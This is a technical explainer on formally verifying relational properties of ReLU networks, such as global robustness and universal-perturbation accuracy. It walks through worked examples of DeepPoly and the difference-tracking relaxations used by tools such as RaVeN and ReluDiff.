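# Cross-execution bounds for verifying relational properties of neural networks

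## What does a verifier bound when a property compares several runs of one network?

Neural network verification aims to prove statements about a trained network for every input in a given set, not only for the inputs that were tested. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, so researchers pick out properties that a good network ought to have. Most of their work concerns robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the output. Testing every possible change is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that an image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even two possible values per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ images to check.

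Robustness in this usual sense concerns one evaluation of the network at a time. Other requirements compare several evaluations. For example, we may require that two similar inputs give similar outputs anywhere in the input space, or that no single distortion fools the network on many images. Programs that prove a network meets such requirements are called relational verifiers.

The networks in question are mostly feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network N takes a vector of numbers x and passes it through L layers. Write h⁽⁰⁾ = x. Each neuron in layer i forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

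z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾,  h⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾) = max(0, z⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here z is a neuron's input and h is its output. Training has already fixed the weights W and the constants b. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the network's output N(x) is z⁽ᴸ⁾. A classifier has one output per label and picks the label with the largest output. A run, or execution, is one evaluation of N on one input.

### Three relational properties

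Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, give the general form of a property over k runs. It consists of a condition Φ on the k inputs and a requirement Ψ on the k outputs, and the verifier has to prove that

for all x′₁, …, x′ₖ: Φ(x′₁, …, x′ₖ) ⇒ Ψ(N(x′₁), …, N(x′ₖ))

or else produce inputs that violate it. The condition Φ confines each input to some region, and it also contains an input relation, a constraint that links the inputs to one another. Computer scientists call such a statement a hyperproperty, because a single run can neither satisfy nor violate it.

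Global robustness involves two runs. A hat marks everything that belongs to the second run, and ‖x − x̂‖∞ denotes the largest difference between x and x̂ in any one coordinate. Output j of the network is globally robust on an input region X, with input distance ε and output distance δ, if

for all x, x̂ in X: ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ |Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x̂)| ≤ δ

An adaptive cruise control, for example, should choose almost the same acceleration for two almost identical sensor readings. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this case to explain why local robustness, meaning robustness around one chosen input, is too weak for control systems. In *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022) add that relying on local robustness is impractical, because a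 vehicle meets inputs that nobody knew in advance and a new local proof for each one takes too long to compute while it drives.

The verifier has to bound the difference between two runs, written Δ and defined as the first run's value minus the second's. If it can show that the output difference ΔNⱼ always lies between −0.3 and 0.3, it has proved global robustness for every δ of 0.3 or more. Inside the network, the differences between a neuron and its counterpart in the other run, Δz = z − ẑ and Δh = h − ĥ, are called difference neurons.

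The k-UAP accuracy concerns universal adversarial perturbations, in which an attacker adds one and the same pattern v to many inputs. Take k inputs x₁, …, xₖ with known labels, and let μ(v) be the number of them that N still classifies correctly after the addition of v. Then

k-UAP accuracy = (1/k) · min μ(v), over all v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

If the worst possible pattern makes a network misread three photographs out of ten, the network's 10-UAP accuracy on them is 70%. The input relation is that every run receives the same pattern v. An attacker who could choose a separate pattern for each image would cause at least as many errors, and often more, but Banerjee and Singh argue that practical attacks tend to use a shared pattern. They also rely on a statistical result by Zeng and colleagues to estimate UAP accuracy over a whole distribution from k-UAP accuracy on images drawn at random from it.

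The margin of a run is the correct label's output minus the highest output among the other labels. Run i fails when its margin mᵢ(v) is negative, where v is the pattern shared by all runs. For two images, no shared pattern fools the network on both if the larger of m₁(v) and m₂(v) is at least zero for every allowed v. The verifier therefore needs a lower bound on the minimum of max(m₁(v), m₂(v)) over all allowed v. Either margin can be negative for some v, as long as the other is not negative for the same v.

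Worst-case Hamming distance applies the same idea to strings. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, so a network that reads the digit images 0110 as 0010 has made an error of distance 1. Banerjee and Singh consider k images of binary digits and a common perturbation such as a faulty scanner might cause, and define

worst-case Hamming distance = k − min μ(v), over all v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

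The minimum is the one in the definition of k-UAP accuracy. A method that bounds it from below therefore serves for both properties.

### Exact answers and their cost

Each of these definitions involves the largest or smallest value of something over a set of inputs, so verification is an optimization problem. A linear program (LP) maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of variables, subject to inequalities between weighted sums. Algorithms can solve LPs in time polynomial in the number of variables and constraints. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers. This makes the problem NP-hard even if those variables can only be 0 or 1, according to *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming* (2020), so no known algorithm solves all MILPs in polynomial time.

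The weighted sums in a network fit into an LP directly. The ReLU does not, because its graph has a kink at zero. Suppose a preliminary calculation has shown that a neuron's input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, then h = z throughout, and if u ≤ 0, then h = 0 throughout. In both cases the neuron is stable and causes no difficulty. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable ReLU exactly with one additional variable q:

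h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uq,  h ≤ z − l(1 − q),  q ∈ {0, 1}

The constraints force h = z when q = 1 and h = 0 when q = 0. A verifier encodes a relational property by writing these constraints once for each run and adding the input relation, which is linear in all three examples above.

The exact approach is hard to scale because it needs a binary variable for each unstable ReLU in each run. A network with 100 unstable ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states. Ten runs need 1,000 binary variables, with up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but Banerjee and Singh still judge the exact approach practically infeasible over k runs, even for small networks.

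Exact methods have verified much larger networks when the property concerns a single run. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs exactly. For one MNIST classifier and perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, they found a misclassified variant for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the rest had none. They attribute much of this success to stability, since a large fraction of the ReLUs never switch within a small region around one image. Global robustness covers the entire input domain, where far more ReLUs presumably switch, and verifying it also requires two copies of the network. Wang and colleagues reported that exact methods could not certify global robustness within a day for networks of more than 64 neurons.

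Exact methods have improved since then, though mainly for single runs. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, observe that the main families of complete verifiers all use one binary variable, or one split into two cases, for each unstable ReLU. By rewriting ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2, they halve the number of variables needed in the final layer. They also prove that no such reduction is possible in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their verifier partly works around this by treating each intermediate layer in turn as the last, which tightens the bounds for the layers after it. It reduces timeouts by up to 40% relative to β-CROWN, a leading verifier that splits cases on graphics processors. However, a constant-factor improvement of this size does little to offset the growth in binary variables with every added run.

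### Sound but incomplete verification

The usual solution is to give up exactness and let q take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into an LP. The LP admits every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce, so any bound that holds for the LP also holds for the network.

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it always proves a true one. A verifier that works with an enlarged set is sound but generally incomplete. In an example from Albarghouthi, a network has two labels, and the analysis shows that the first output lies in [0.1, 0.2] and the second in [0.3, 0.4]. This proves that the second label wins for every input in the region. If the second interval were [0.15, 0.4], the two would overlap, and the verifier could conclude nothing. The overlap may come from a real input for which the first label wins, or only from values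 that the analysis added.

For the relational properties, a sound verifier can err only on the cautious side. The output difference and Hamming distance it certifies may be too large, and the k-UAP accuracy it certifies may be too low. If the true accuracy is 80%, for example, the verifier may report 60% but not 90%.

An incomplete verifier can also raise false alarms by reporting a counterexample that the real network does not exhibit. Fukuda and colleagues describe checking a suspicious pair of inputs by running the network on both and comparing the outputs. If the outputs are close enough, the alarm was false, but the property remains unproved. Tjeng and colleagues note that complete verifiers, too, resolve only some of the queries under a time limit.

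### DeepPoly and back-substitution

Solving an LP for each neuron of a large network is slow, and much of the later work on relational properties builds on DeepPoly, a faster method that Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019. DeepPoly belongs to abstract interpretation, a family of techniques that compute with sets containing all possible values instead of single values. For each neuron, it stores a lower and an upper bound as linear expressions in earlier neurons, and another pair as numbers.

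For a weighted sum, both linear bounds equal the sum itself, and no precision is lost. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly uses a linear relaxation, a pair of straight lines that enclose the function on the interval from l to u:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The upper line connects (l, 0) and (u, u). Because the ReLU is convex, its graph cannot rise above this line between these points. The lower line is sound for any permitted α because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive, which are the values of h in those two cases.

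The tightest convex enclosure of the ReLU is a triangle with two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. Allowing q to be fractional in the MILP encoding gives the same triangle. DeepPoly keeps only one lower line per neuron, because keeping both would give 2ᵖ lower bounds on a weighted sum containing p such neurons with positive weights. It chooses h ≥ 0 (α = 0) when u ≤ −l and h ≥ z (α = 1) otherwise, which minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

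The verifier uses the linear bounds in back-substitution. It starts with a neuron's weighted sum and replaces each earlier neuron with that neuron's own linear bound, layer by layer, until only network inputs remain. For an upper bound, it substitutes upper bounds where the weight is positive and lower bounds where the weight is negative. For a lower bound, it does the reverse.

Singh and colleagues give a small example. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both sums lie in [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. With l = −2 and u = 2 the relaxation gives

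0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 1,  0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 1

The next layer contains z₃ = h₁ + h₂ and z₄ = h₁ − h₂. Since h₁ and h₂ are each at most 2, plain interval arithmetic yields z₃ ≤ 4. Back-substitution does better:

z₃ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.5z₂ + 2 = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The bound improves because x₂ enters z₁ with a plus sign and z₂ with a minus sign, so it cancels. Interval arithmetic had already discarded the information about these signs. The true maximum of z₃ is 2, so the new bound is sound but still loose. For z₄, the same procedure gives [−2, 2], as interval arithmetic does, because no input cancels.

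At the end of the example, after another ReLU layer, the network has two outputs, y₁ = h₃ + h₄ + 1 and y₂ = h₄, and the task is to prove that y₁ is always larger. DeepPoly's numerical bounds are [1, 5.5] for y₁ and [0, 2] for y₂. Subtracting these intervals shows only that y₁ − y₂ is at least −1, so the proof fails. If the verifier instead treats y₁ − y₂ as a new neuron and substitutes backwards, h₄ cancels and the difference lies in [1, 4], which proves the property. Both attempts use the same network and relaxation, and differ only in whether the verifier subtracts before or after it reduces the expressions to numbers.

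In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, back-substitution for one neuron takes on the order of n²L steps. On an MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units and perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel, Singh and colleagues proved 69% of the robustness properties with DeepPoly and 46% with DeepZ, the best earlier method they tested. On their largest network, with 88,500 hidden units, they proved 97% with either method, but DeepPoly took an average of 400 seconds and DeepZ took 133. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) lists DeepPoly among the most widely used certifiers of its kind.

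DeepPoly loses precision only at unstable ReLUs, but even one can be enough to make a proof fail. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a network with two outputs and a single unstable ReLU. The difference between the outputs is always at least 0.5, but DeepPoly's lower bound is −0.5, so it fails to prove a true property. Using linear programming to narrow the ranges of the inputs and the unstable neuron, then rerunning DeepPoly, raises the bound to 0.25, which is enough to prove the property.

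DeepPoly's linear bounds relate neurons only within a single run. The relational verifier RaVeN relies on DiffPoly, an extension of DeepPoly that adds bounds on Δz and Δh, the differences between corresponding neurons in two runs. To compute these, DiffPoly also needs linear upper and lower bounds on ReLU(z) − ReLU(ẑ).

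## What is lost when each run is bounded on its own?

The simplest way to bound an output difference is to compute the output range of one run and subtract that range from itself. A network with one input and two hidden neurons shows how much precision this gives away. Let x lie in [0, 1], and let the second input x̂ lie in the same interval, at most 0.1 from x. The network computes

z₁ = x − 0.5,  z₂ = x + 0.5,  o = h₁ − h₂ = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

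Since z₂ is at least 0.5, its ReLU is stable and h₂ = x + 0.5. The other ReLU is unstable, because z₁ ranges over [−0.5, 0.5]. Taking its two cases separately gives

o = −x − 0.5 if x ≤ 0.5,  o = −1 if x ≥ 0.5

The output falls from −0.5 to −1 over the first half of the interval and stays at −1 over the second half. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so two outputs differ by no more than their inputs do, and Δo lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. The inputs x = 0 and x̂ = 0.1 give outputs of −0.5 and −0.6, so Δo reaches 0.1, and swapping the inputs gives −0.1.

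A per-execution analysis bounds each run separately and combines the results only at the end. The exact range is [−1, −0.5] for both o in one run and ô in the other. These ranges alone allow o to be −0.5 while ô is −1, or the reverse, so subtracting them gives [−0.5, 0.5] for o − ô. This interval is five times too wide, even though the range for each run is exact.

If the two inputs are identical, both runs perform the same calculation and the true difference is 0. The range of each run is still [−1, −0.5], so subtraction still gives [−0.5, 0.5]. Subtraction doesn't use the permitted distance between the inputs. In general, subtracting ranges cannot certify global robustness for any δ smaller than the output's full spread over the input region, however small ε is. A cruise controller that sometimes brakes hard and sometimes accelerates hard could not be certified this way for a small δ, even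 if it responded very smoothly to its sensors.

### Two sources of loss

Practical verifiers do not usually find the exact range of a run either. For the unstable ReLU in the example, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, and DeepPoly's rule selects the lower line h₁ ≥ 0. The relaxation is 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ 0.5z₁ + 0.25, and back-substitution yields

−x − 0.5 ≤ o ≤ −0.5x − 0.5

so o lies in [−1.5, −0.5]. The table compares this with cruder and better analyses of the same run.

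| Analysis of each run | Range of o | Bound on Δo after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−1.5, 0] | ±1.5 |
| DeepPoly | [−1.5, −0.5] | ±1 |
| Exact | [−1, −0.5] | ±0.5 |
| True difference | | ±0.1 |

DeepPoly's bound of 1 exceeds the true value by 0.9. Relaxation error accounts for 0.5 of this, and the missing input relation accounts for the other 0.4. In this example, replacing the lower line h₁ ≥ 0 with h₁ ≥ z₁ removes the relaxation error, because back-substitution then gives the exact range. The other 0.4 remains whichever lower line the verifier uses.

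Relaxation also loses precision when the verifier keeps the input relation. Suppose the verifier knows the inputs are identical, and take x = x̂ = 0.5. Then z₁ and ẑ₁ are both 0, and so are the two ReLU outputs. However, the triangle relaxation allows each ReLU output to take any value from 0 to 0.25. A linear program can therefore set h₁ = 0.25 and ĥ₁ = 0, which produces an output difference of 0.25 between two runs on the same input.

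A ReLU gives equal outputs for equal inputs, but its relaxation allows a range of outputs for each input, so two runs with the same input can take different ones. If both runs had the same error, subtracting one output from the other would cancel it. The verifier treats the errors as independent, so it has to allow for the worst combination.

The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where its height is −lu/(u − l). This height depends on the range of z over the whole input region, not on the distance between the two inputs. If ε shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, the true difference shrinks with it, but the possible error stays at 0.25. Wang and colleagues use the same height as a score for choosing which ReLUs in a single copy to encode exactly, since the tallest triangle allows the largest error.

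In a deep network, each layer's weights can amplify the previous layer's errors, and wider ranges make more of the later ReLUs unstable. There is some evidence of how much this matters from a related problem, comparing two different networks on the same input, such as a network before and after some of its weights are removed. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern et al., 2024) reports that early work found ordinary verifiers inefficient for this task because approximation errors accumulated independently in the two networks, and that a later study disputed this. In the paper's own experiments, specialised tools still outperform the best general verifiers when the two networks have similar weights.

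### Why better single-run bounds are not enough

A sound interval for o must contain every value o can take, including −1 and −0.5, so it can be no smaller than [−1, −0.5]. Even with a complete verifier, subtracting two such intervals can therefore achieve bounds of ±0.5 but no tighter.

Banerjee and Singh conclude that verifiers that are complete for single runs are incomplete for relational properties. For example, two images may each have a perturbation that fools the network even though no single perturbation works on both, and analyzing each image separately cannot establish that no shared perturbation exists. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, make the same criticism of the leading complete verifiers.

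Cutting the input region into small pieces recovers some of the lost information. If the verifier divides [0, 1] into ten pieces of width 0.1, then x lies in one piece and x̂ lies in that piece or within 0.1 of it. Subtracting the exact output ranges over these intervals bounds the output difference by at most ±0.2. But the method needs ten pieces for one input, 100 for two inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for an MNIST image. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier methods that certify robustness region by region.

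*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) compares a relational verifier, RaVeN, with two strong single-run verifiers, MNBaB and α,β-CROWN. Both single-run verifiers split cases to tighten their bounds and are complete for single runs of ReLU networks. One task was to bound the worst-case Hamming distance, here the number of misread digits, for strings of 20 digit images under a shared perturbation of up to 0.25 per pixel. The average bound was 10 for RaVeN, 18 for MNBaB and 18.5 for α,β-CROWN, although the single-run verifiers each had up to two minutes per image. The time limit may explain part of why their bounds were looser, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ignoring the shared perturbation.

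However, RaVeN did not beat α,β-CROWN in one setting, where the network used the smooth sigmoid function instead of ReLUs and the perturbations were small. RaVeN started from a simpler single-run analysis, so relaxing each run more tightly can matter more than linking the runs.

### Three levels of linking

Some relational verifiers do not connect the runs at all, some connect only the inputs, and others also connect the hidden neurons at every layer.

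*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) checks whether a network makes the same decision about any two similar people, where similar means that no feature differs by more than a set tolerance. It places two copies of the network side by side, treats the pair as one larger network, called a product network, and passes this to a complete solver together with the constraint that the two people are similar. The verifier therefore keeps the relation between the two inputs. Two later papers, one by Banerjee and Singh and the other by Banerjee and colleagues, wrongly cite it as an example of a verifier with no link between the runs.

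The description does fit the bound Khedr and Shoukry use in training. To make it easy to compute, they drop the similarity constraint and bound |N(x) − N(x̂)| over all pairs of people. They prove that the network is fair if this bound reaches zero. But that can happen only if the network gives everyone in the input region the same score, since the pairs include the people with the highest and lowest scores. The bound penalizes large differences during training, and the complete verifier is still needed to certify the trained network.

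CertiFair's verifier also shows that linking the runs only at the input can be enough. If the solver treats every ReLU exactly, the inputs determine all later values, so further links between the runs add no information. Links at hidden layers become useful when the verifier relaxes the ReLUs to save time.

Zeng and colleagues combined an input link with relaxation in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (2023). They argue that bounds for individual images are loose because they ignore that all images share one perturbation. Their method first analyses each run separately to obtain linear bounds on its outputs in terms of its inputs. It then places the bounds for all runs in one optimization problem, in which every run has the same perturbation v. This restores the input relation, but each linear bound already contains the relaxation errors of its own run.

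Banerjee and colleagues follow one small network through all three levels. It has two inputs and computes

z₁ = x₁ − x₂,  z₂ = −2x₁ + x₂

Its outputs are h₁ − h₂ for the first label and h₂ − h₁ for the second. The first label is correct for the input (14, 11), and the second is correct for (11, 14). An attacker may add the same perturbation v to both inputs, changing each coordinate by at most 6. The verifier must again show that the larger of the two margins is never negative.

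The attacker can fool the network on either input alone. Adding (−6, 6) to the first input gives (8, 17) and a margin of −2, and adding (6, −6) to the second gives (17, 8) and a margin of −18. Both margins are the lowest possible for their inputs. The two perturbations point in opposite directions, though, and neither fools the network on the other input. The property holds, but analysing each input separately cannot prove it, even if each analysis is exact.

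| What the verifier links | Lower bound on the larger margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with DeepZ for each run | −13.25 |
| Nothing, with an exact analysis of each run | −2 |
| Inputs only | −5.306 |
| Inputs, with the relaxation of every layer in one program | −1.564 |
| Inputs and the differences at every layer | 0 |

All the rows except the second come from Banerjee and colleagues. Linking the inputs more than halves the error of the separate DeepZ analyses, but the result is still worse than the −2 from exact separate analyses. In this example, the relaxation errors that remain after linking the inputs worsen the result more than a missing link alone does. Writing out the relaxation of every layer, instead of condensing each run into a few linear bounds, raises the value to −1.564. Only the constraints on differences between hidden neurons bring it to 0 and prove the property.

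Wang and colleagues had already used such constraints for global robustness. Their basic twin-network encoding links the two runs only at the inputs and outputs, while their interleaving encoding links them at every hidden neuron. Their example network has two inputs in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and one output, and the two runs' inputs differ by at most 0.1 per coordinate. The true range of the output difference has width 0.4. After relaxation, they report a width of 4.35 for the basic encoding and 0.55 for the interleaving one.

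The first figure makes the basic encoding look worse than it is. The same relaxation confines the output of each run to [0, 1.44], so subtracting the two ranges would give a width of 2.88. The links at hidden neurons still narrow the range to about a fifth of that width.

The reason is visible in the first layer, where one neuron computes z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂. Its value can lie anywhere in [−1.5, 1.5], but the difference between the runs, Δz₁ = Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂, lies in [−0.15, 0.15]. A verifier that stores only the first range has to allow for the two runs being 3 apart at this neuron. If it also stores the second range, it can limit the gap to 0.15.

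The same calculation works at every layer. Both runs use the same weights and constants, so the constants cancel in the subtraction:

Δz⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾Δh⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾

This equation is exact. A verifier such as RaVeN, or the newer SABRE by Fukuda and colleagues, starts with the permitted input differences and applies the equation layer by layer. Between one weighted sum and the next, the verifier must turn a bound on Δz into a bound on Δh, and only this step requires a relaxation.

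## How can the difference between two ReLU outputs be enclosed by straight lines?

At each ReLU, the verifier must bound Δh given a range for Δz. From here on, [l, u] is the range of Δz, and [a, b] and [â, b̂] are the ranges of z and ẑ.

The same Δz can produce different values of Δh. Suppose Δz = 0.1. If z = 5 and ẑ = 4.9, the ReLU passes both values through and Δh is 0.1. If both inputs are negative, Δh is 0. If z = 0.04 and ẑ = −0.06, Δh is 0.04. The verifier therefore has to enclose every value of Δh that is possible for a given Δz.

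### Two properties of the ReLU

The enclosure rests on two facts. The ReLU never decreases, so z ≥ ẑ implies h ≥ ĥ. It also never stretches a distance, so |Δh| ≤ |Δz|. To see why, take the segment of the number line between ẑ and z. The ReLU collapses the part below zero to a single point and leaves the part above zero unchanged. The distance between the outputs is the length of the part above zero, which cannot exceed the length of the whole segment. Together, the two facts give

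0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz if Δz ≥ 0,  Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0 if Δz ≤ 0

Δh always lies between 0 and Δz. This is the tightest bound that Δz alone can give, because shifting both ReLU inputs across zero while keeping Δz fixed produces every value in that range.

If Δz is exactly 0, then Δh is also exactly 0, but verifiers that do not track differences can miss this. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) studied the related problem of comparing two similar networks on the same input, and one of its tests compared a network with an identical copy. DeepPoly could not prove that the outputs agree, and ReluVal, which repeatedly splits the input region, ran for several hours without finishing. The ReluDiff tool, which bounds the differences layer by layer, finished in less than a second.

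### The two lines

When l is negative and u positive, the region between 0 and Δz has a kink at the origin, and a linear program or back-substitution needs straight lines. The upper limit of the region is max(0, Δz), which is the ReLU function applied to Δz. As with a single ReLU, the line joining its endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u) lies on or above it. The lower limit is min(0, Δz), which bends the other way, so the line joining (l, l) and (u, 0) lies on or below it. These lines give the relaxation

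l(u − Δz)/(u − l) ≤ Δh ≤ u(Δz − l)/(u − l)

The upper line rises from 0 at Δz = l, so it is never negative on the interval. It equals Δz at the right end, and its slope, u/(u − l), is less than 1, so it is at least Δz everywhere to the left. The same argument with the endpoints swapped shows that the lower line is never above 0 or Δz.

A verifier that knows only the range of Δz can't choose better lines. Any sound upper line must be at least 0 at Δz = l and at least u at Δz = u, and this one equals those minimum values at both points. DeepPoly, by contrast, has to choose between two lower lines for a single ReLU, and neither is better everywhere.

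Between Δz = l and Δz = u, the lines enclose a four-sided region with corners (l, l), (l, 0), (u, u) and (u, 0). Its area is (u − l)²/2. The possible values of Δh fill only two triangles that meet at the origin, with areas l²/2 and u²/2. The remaining area, or slack, is −lu, with half above the triangles and half below. The slack is half of the enclosed region when l = −u. Its share is much smaller when the interval is lopsided, falling to about 2% for l = −0.01 and u = 1.

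The lines are furthest from the true limits at Δz = 0, where Δh must be 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −lu/(u − l) in either direction. In the one-input example of the previous section, Δz₁ lies in [−0.1, 0.1], so this error is 0.05. Relaxing the two runs separately allowed an error of 0.25, however close the inputs were. The difference relaxation's error shrinks with the permitted distance and is 0.0005 at a distance of 0.001.

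Wang and colleagues introduced the two lines to global robustness verification in 2022, and Fukuda and colleagues report that RaVeN adopted this strategy in DiffPoly. Wang and colleagues subtract the runs in the opposite order, which leaves the formulas unchanged. They also use the largest vertical gap between the lines, which is the larger of −l and u, to decide which ReLUs to encode exactly. This gap occurs at one end of the interval, and the lines cannot be tightened there. At Δz = u, for example, every value of Δh from 0 to u is possible. But each pair of runs has only one correct value of Δh, so the gap is a reasonable measure of the uncertainty that the relaxation leaves.

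*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had already proved these linear bounds for two similar networks on the same input. Before that, *ReluDiff* generally used constant bounds whenever a ReLU was unstable, which amounts to enclosing Δh between horizontal lines. Replacing the horizontal lines at l and u with the sloping ones halves the enclosed area. The sloping lines also keep Δz in the formula, so terms can still cancel in later layers.

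As an example, *NeuroDiff* compares a small network with a copy whose weights are rounded to whole numbers. The network has two hidden layers and two inputs, each in [−2, 2]. Bounding each network separately and subtracting puts the output difference in [−21.83, 21.12]. Tracking the difference directly with the horizontal bounds of *ReluDiff* gives most of the improvement, narrowing the interval to [−3.11, 2.56]. The sloping lines narrow it further to [−1.97, 1.42].

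The same construction works for other activation functions. Suppose the slope of a function always lies between p and q. Its output difference then lies between pΔz and qΔz, and joining the endpoints of the upper and lower limits gives two lines with slopes

(pu − ql)/(u − l) for the lower line,  (qu − pl)/(u − l) for the upper line

The upper line passes through (l, pl) and (u, qu), and the lower line passes through (l, ql) and (u, pu). *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) attributes these lines to RaVeN and adapts them to bound the error from replacing a network's activation functions with polynomials. For the ReLU, p = 0 and q = 1, so the lines reduce to the pair above. This agrees with Fukuda and colleagues' account of DiffPoly.

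### When Δz has a known sign

If l ≥ 0, the first run's input to the ReLU is never below the second's, and 0 ≤ Δh ≤ Δz holds over the whole interval. If u ≤ 0, the bounds are Δz ≤ Δh ≤ 0. In both cases the bounds are already straight lines, so they have none of the slack described above. Wang and colleagues avoid separate formulas by replacing l with min(0, l) and u with max(0, u) in the general pair of lines. When l ≥ 0, for example, the lower line becomes 0 and the upper line becomes Δz.

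When several inputs receive the same perturbation, the sign of Δz is known at the first layer, because the perturbation cancels in the subtraction and Δz is a fixed number. In the two-image example of Banerjee and colleagues from the previous section, the inputs are (14, 11) and (11, 14), with z₁ = x₁ − x₂ and z₂ = −2x₁ + x₂. Δz₁ = 6 and Δz₂ = −9 for any perturbation the attacker adds to both inputs, so 0 ≤ Δh₁ ≤ 6 and −9 ≤ Δh₂ ≤ 0.

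The signs of Δh₁ and Δh₂ are enough to prove the property by hand. The margins of the two runs are 2(h₁ − h₂) and 2(ĥ₂ − ĥ₁), and their sum is 2(Δh₁ − Δh₂). Since Δh₁ is never negative and Δh₂ is never positive, the sum is never negative, so the larger margin can't be negative either. Therefore, no shared perturbation can make the network misclassify both images.

A perturbation can also determine the sign of a difference but not its size. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) gives the example of blackening one pixel, which can only lower its value. In the paper's small network, that pixel feeds only one of the four first-layer neurons, with a positive weight. The other three neurons have the same values in both runs, and the affected neuron's value is never higher in the run with the blackened pixel. If its ReLU is active in that run, it must also be active in the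 original run. The paper's verifier, VHAGaR, adds such relations to an exact MILP encoding. Here, the equalities remove three of the binary variables.

### Nine combinations of states

So far the bounds have used only Δz. The verifier also has the ranges of z and ẑ, which may show that a ReLU is stable. A stable ReLU is either inactive, meaning its input is never positive and it outputs 0, or active, meaning its input is never negative and passes through unchanged. The ReLU can be inactive, active or unstable in each of the two runs, which gives nine combinations.

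When both ReLUs are stable, Δh has an exact linear formula:

- If both are inactive, Δh = 0 − 0 = 0, whatever Δz is.
- If both are active, Δh = z − ẑ = Δz.
- If only the first run's ReLU is active, Δh = z − 0 = z.
- If only the second run's ReLU is active, Δh = 0 − ẑ = −ẑ.

For an unstable ReLU, the verifier substitutes the single-run relaxation introduced with DeepPoly. Write T(z) = b(z − a)/(b − a) for its upper line and αz for its lower line, and T̂(ẑ) and α̂ẑ for the corresponding lines in the second run. Both slopes α and α̂ lie between 0 and 1. Because Δh subtracts ĥ, an upper bound on Δh needs the lower line for ĥ, and a lower bound needs the upper line. If the first run is unstable and the second inactive, for instance, then Δh = h and the single-run lines carry over directly. Swapping the runs reverses the signs and exchanges the lines. The complete table is:

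| First run | Second run | Δh exactly | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | z | z | z |
| inactive | active | −ẑ | −ẑ | −ẑ |
| active | active | Δz | Δz | Δz |
| unstable | inactive | h | αz | T(z) |
| inactive | unstable | −ĥ | −T̂(ẑ) | −α̂ẑ |
| unstable | active | h − ẑ | αz − ẑ | T(z) − ẑ |
| active | unstable | z − ĥ | z − T̂(ẑ) | z − α̂ẑ |
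| unstable | unstable | h − ĥ | αz − T̂(ẑ) | T(z) − α̂ẑ |

Which of the nine combinations can occur depends on the property. In global robustness, both runs take inputs from the same region, so the same analysis gives z and ẑ the same range. The two ReLUs are therefore both inactive, both active or both unstable, unless the verifier has split the problem into cases. For universal perturbations, each run starts from a different image, so any combination can occur.

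The rows that pair an unstable ReLU with an active one can be tightened by bringing Δz back in. Suppose the first run is unstable and the second active. Then h is the larger of z and 0, and subtracting ẑ from both gives

Δh = max(Δz, −ẑ)

In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen and colleagues proved this identity and its mirror image, Δh = min(Δz, z), which holds when the first run is active and the second is unstable. Δz is a lower bound on Δh under the original identity and an upper bound under the mirror image. The lines in the table give the same bounds when α or α̂ equals 1.

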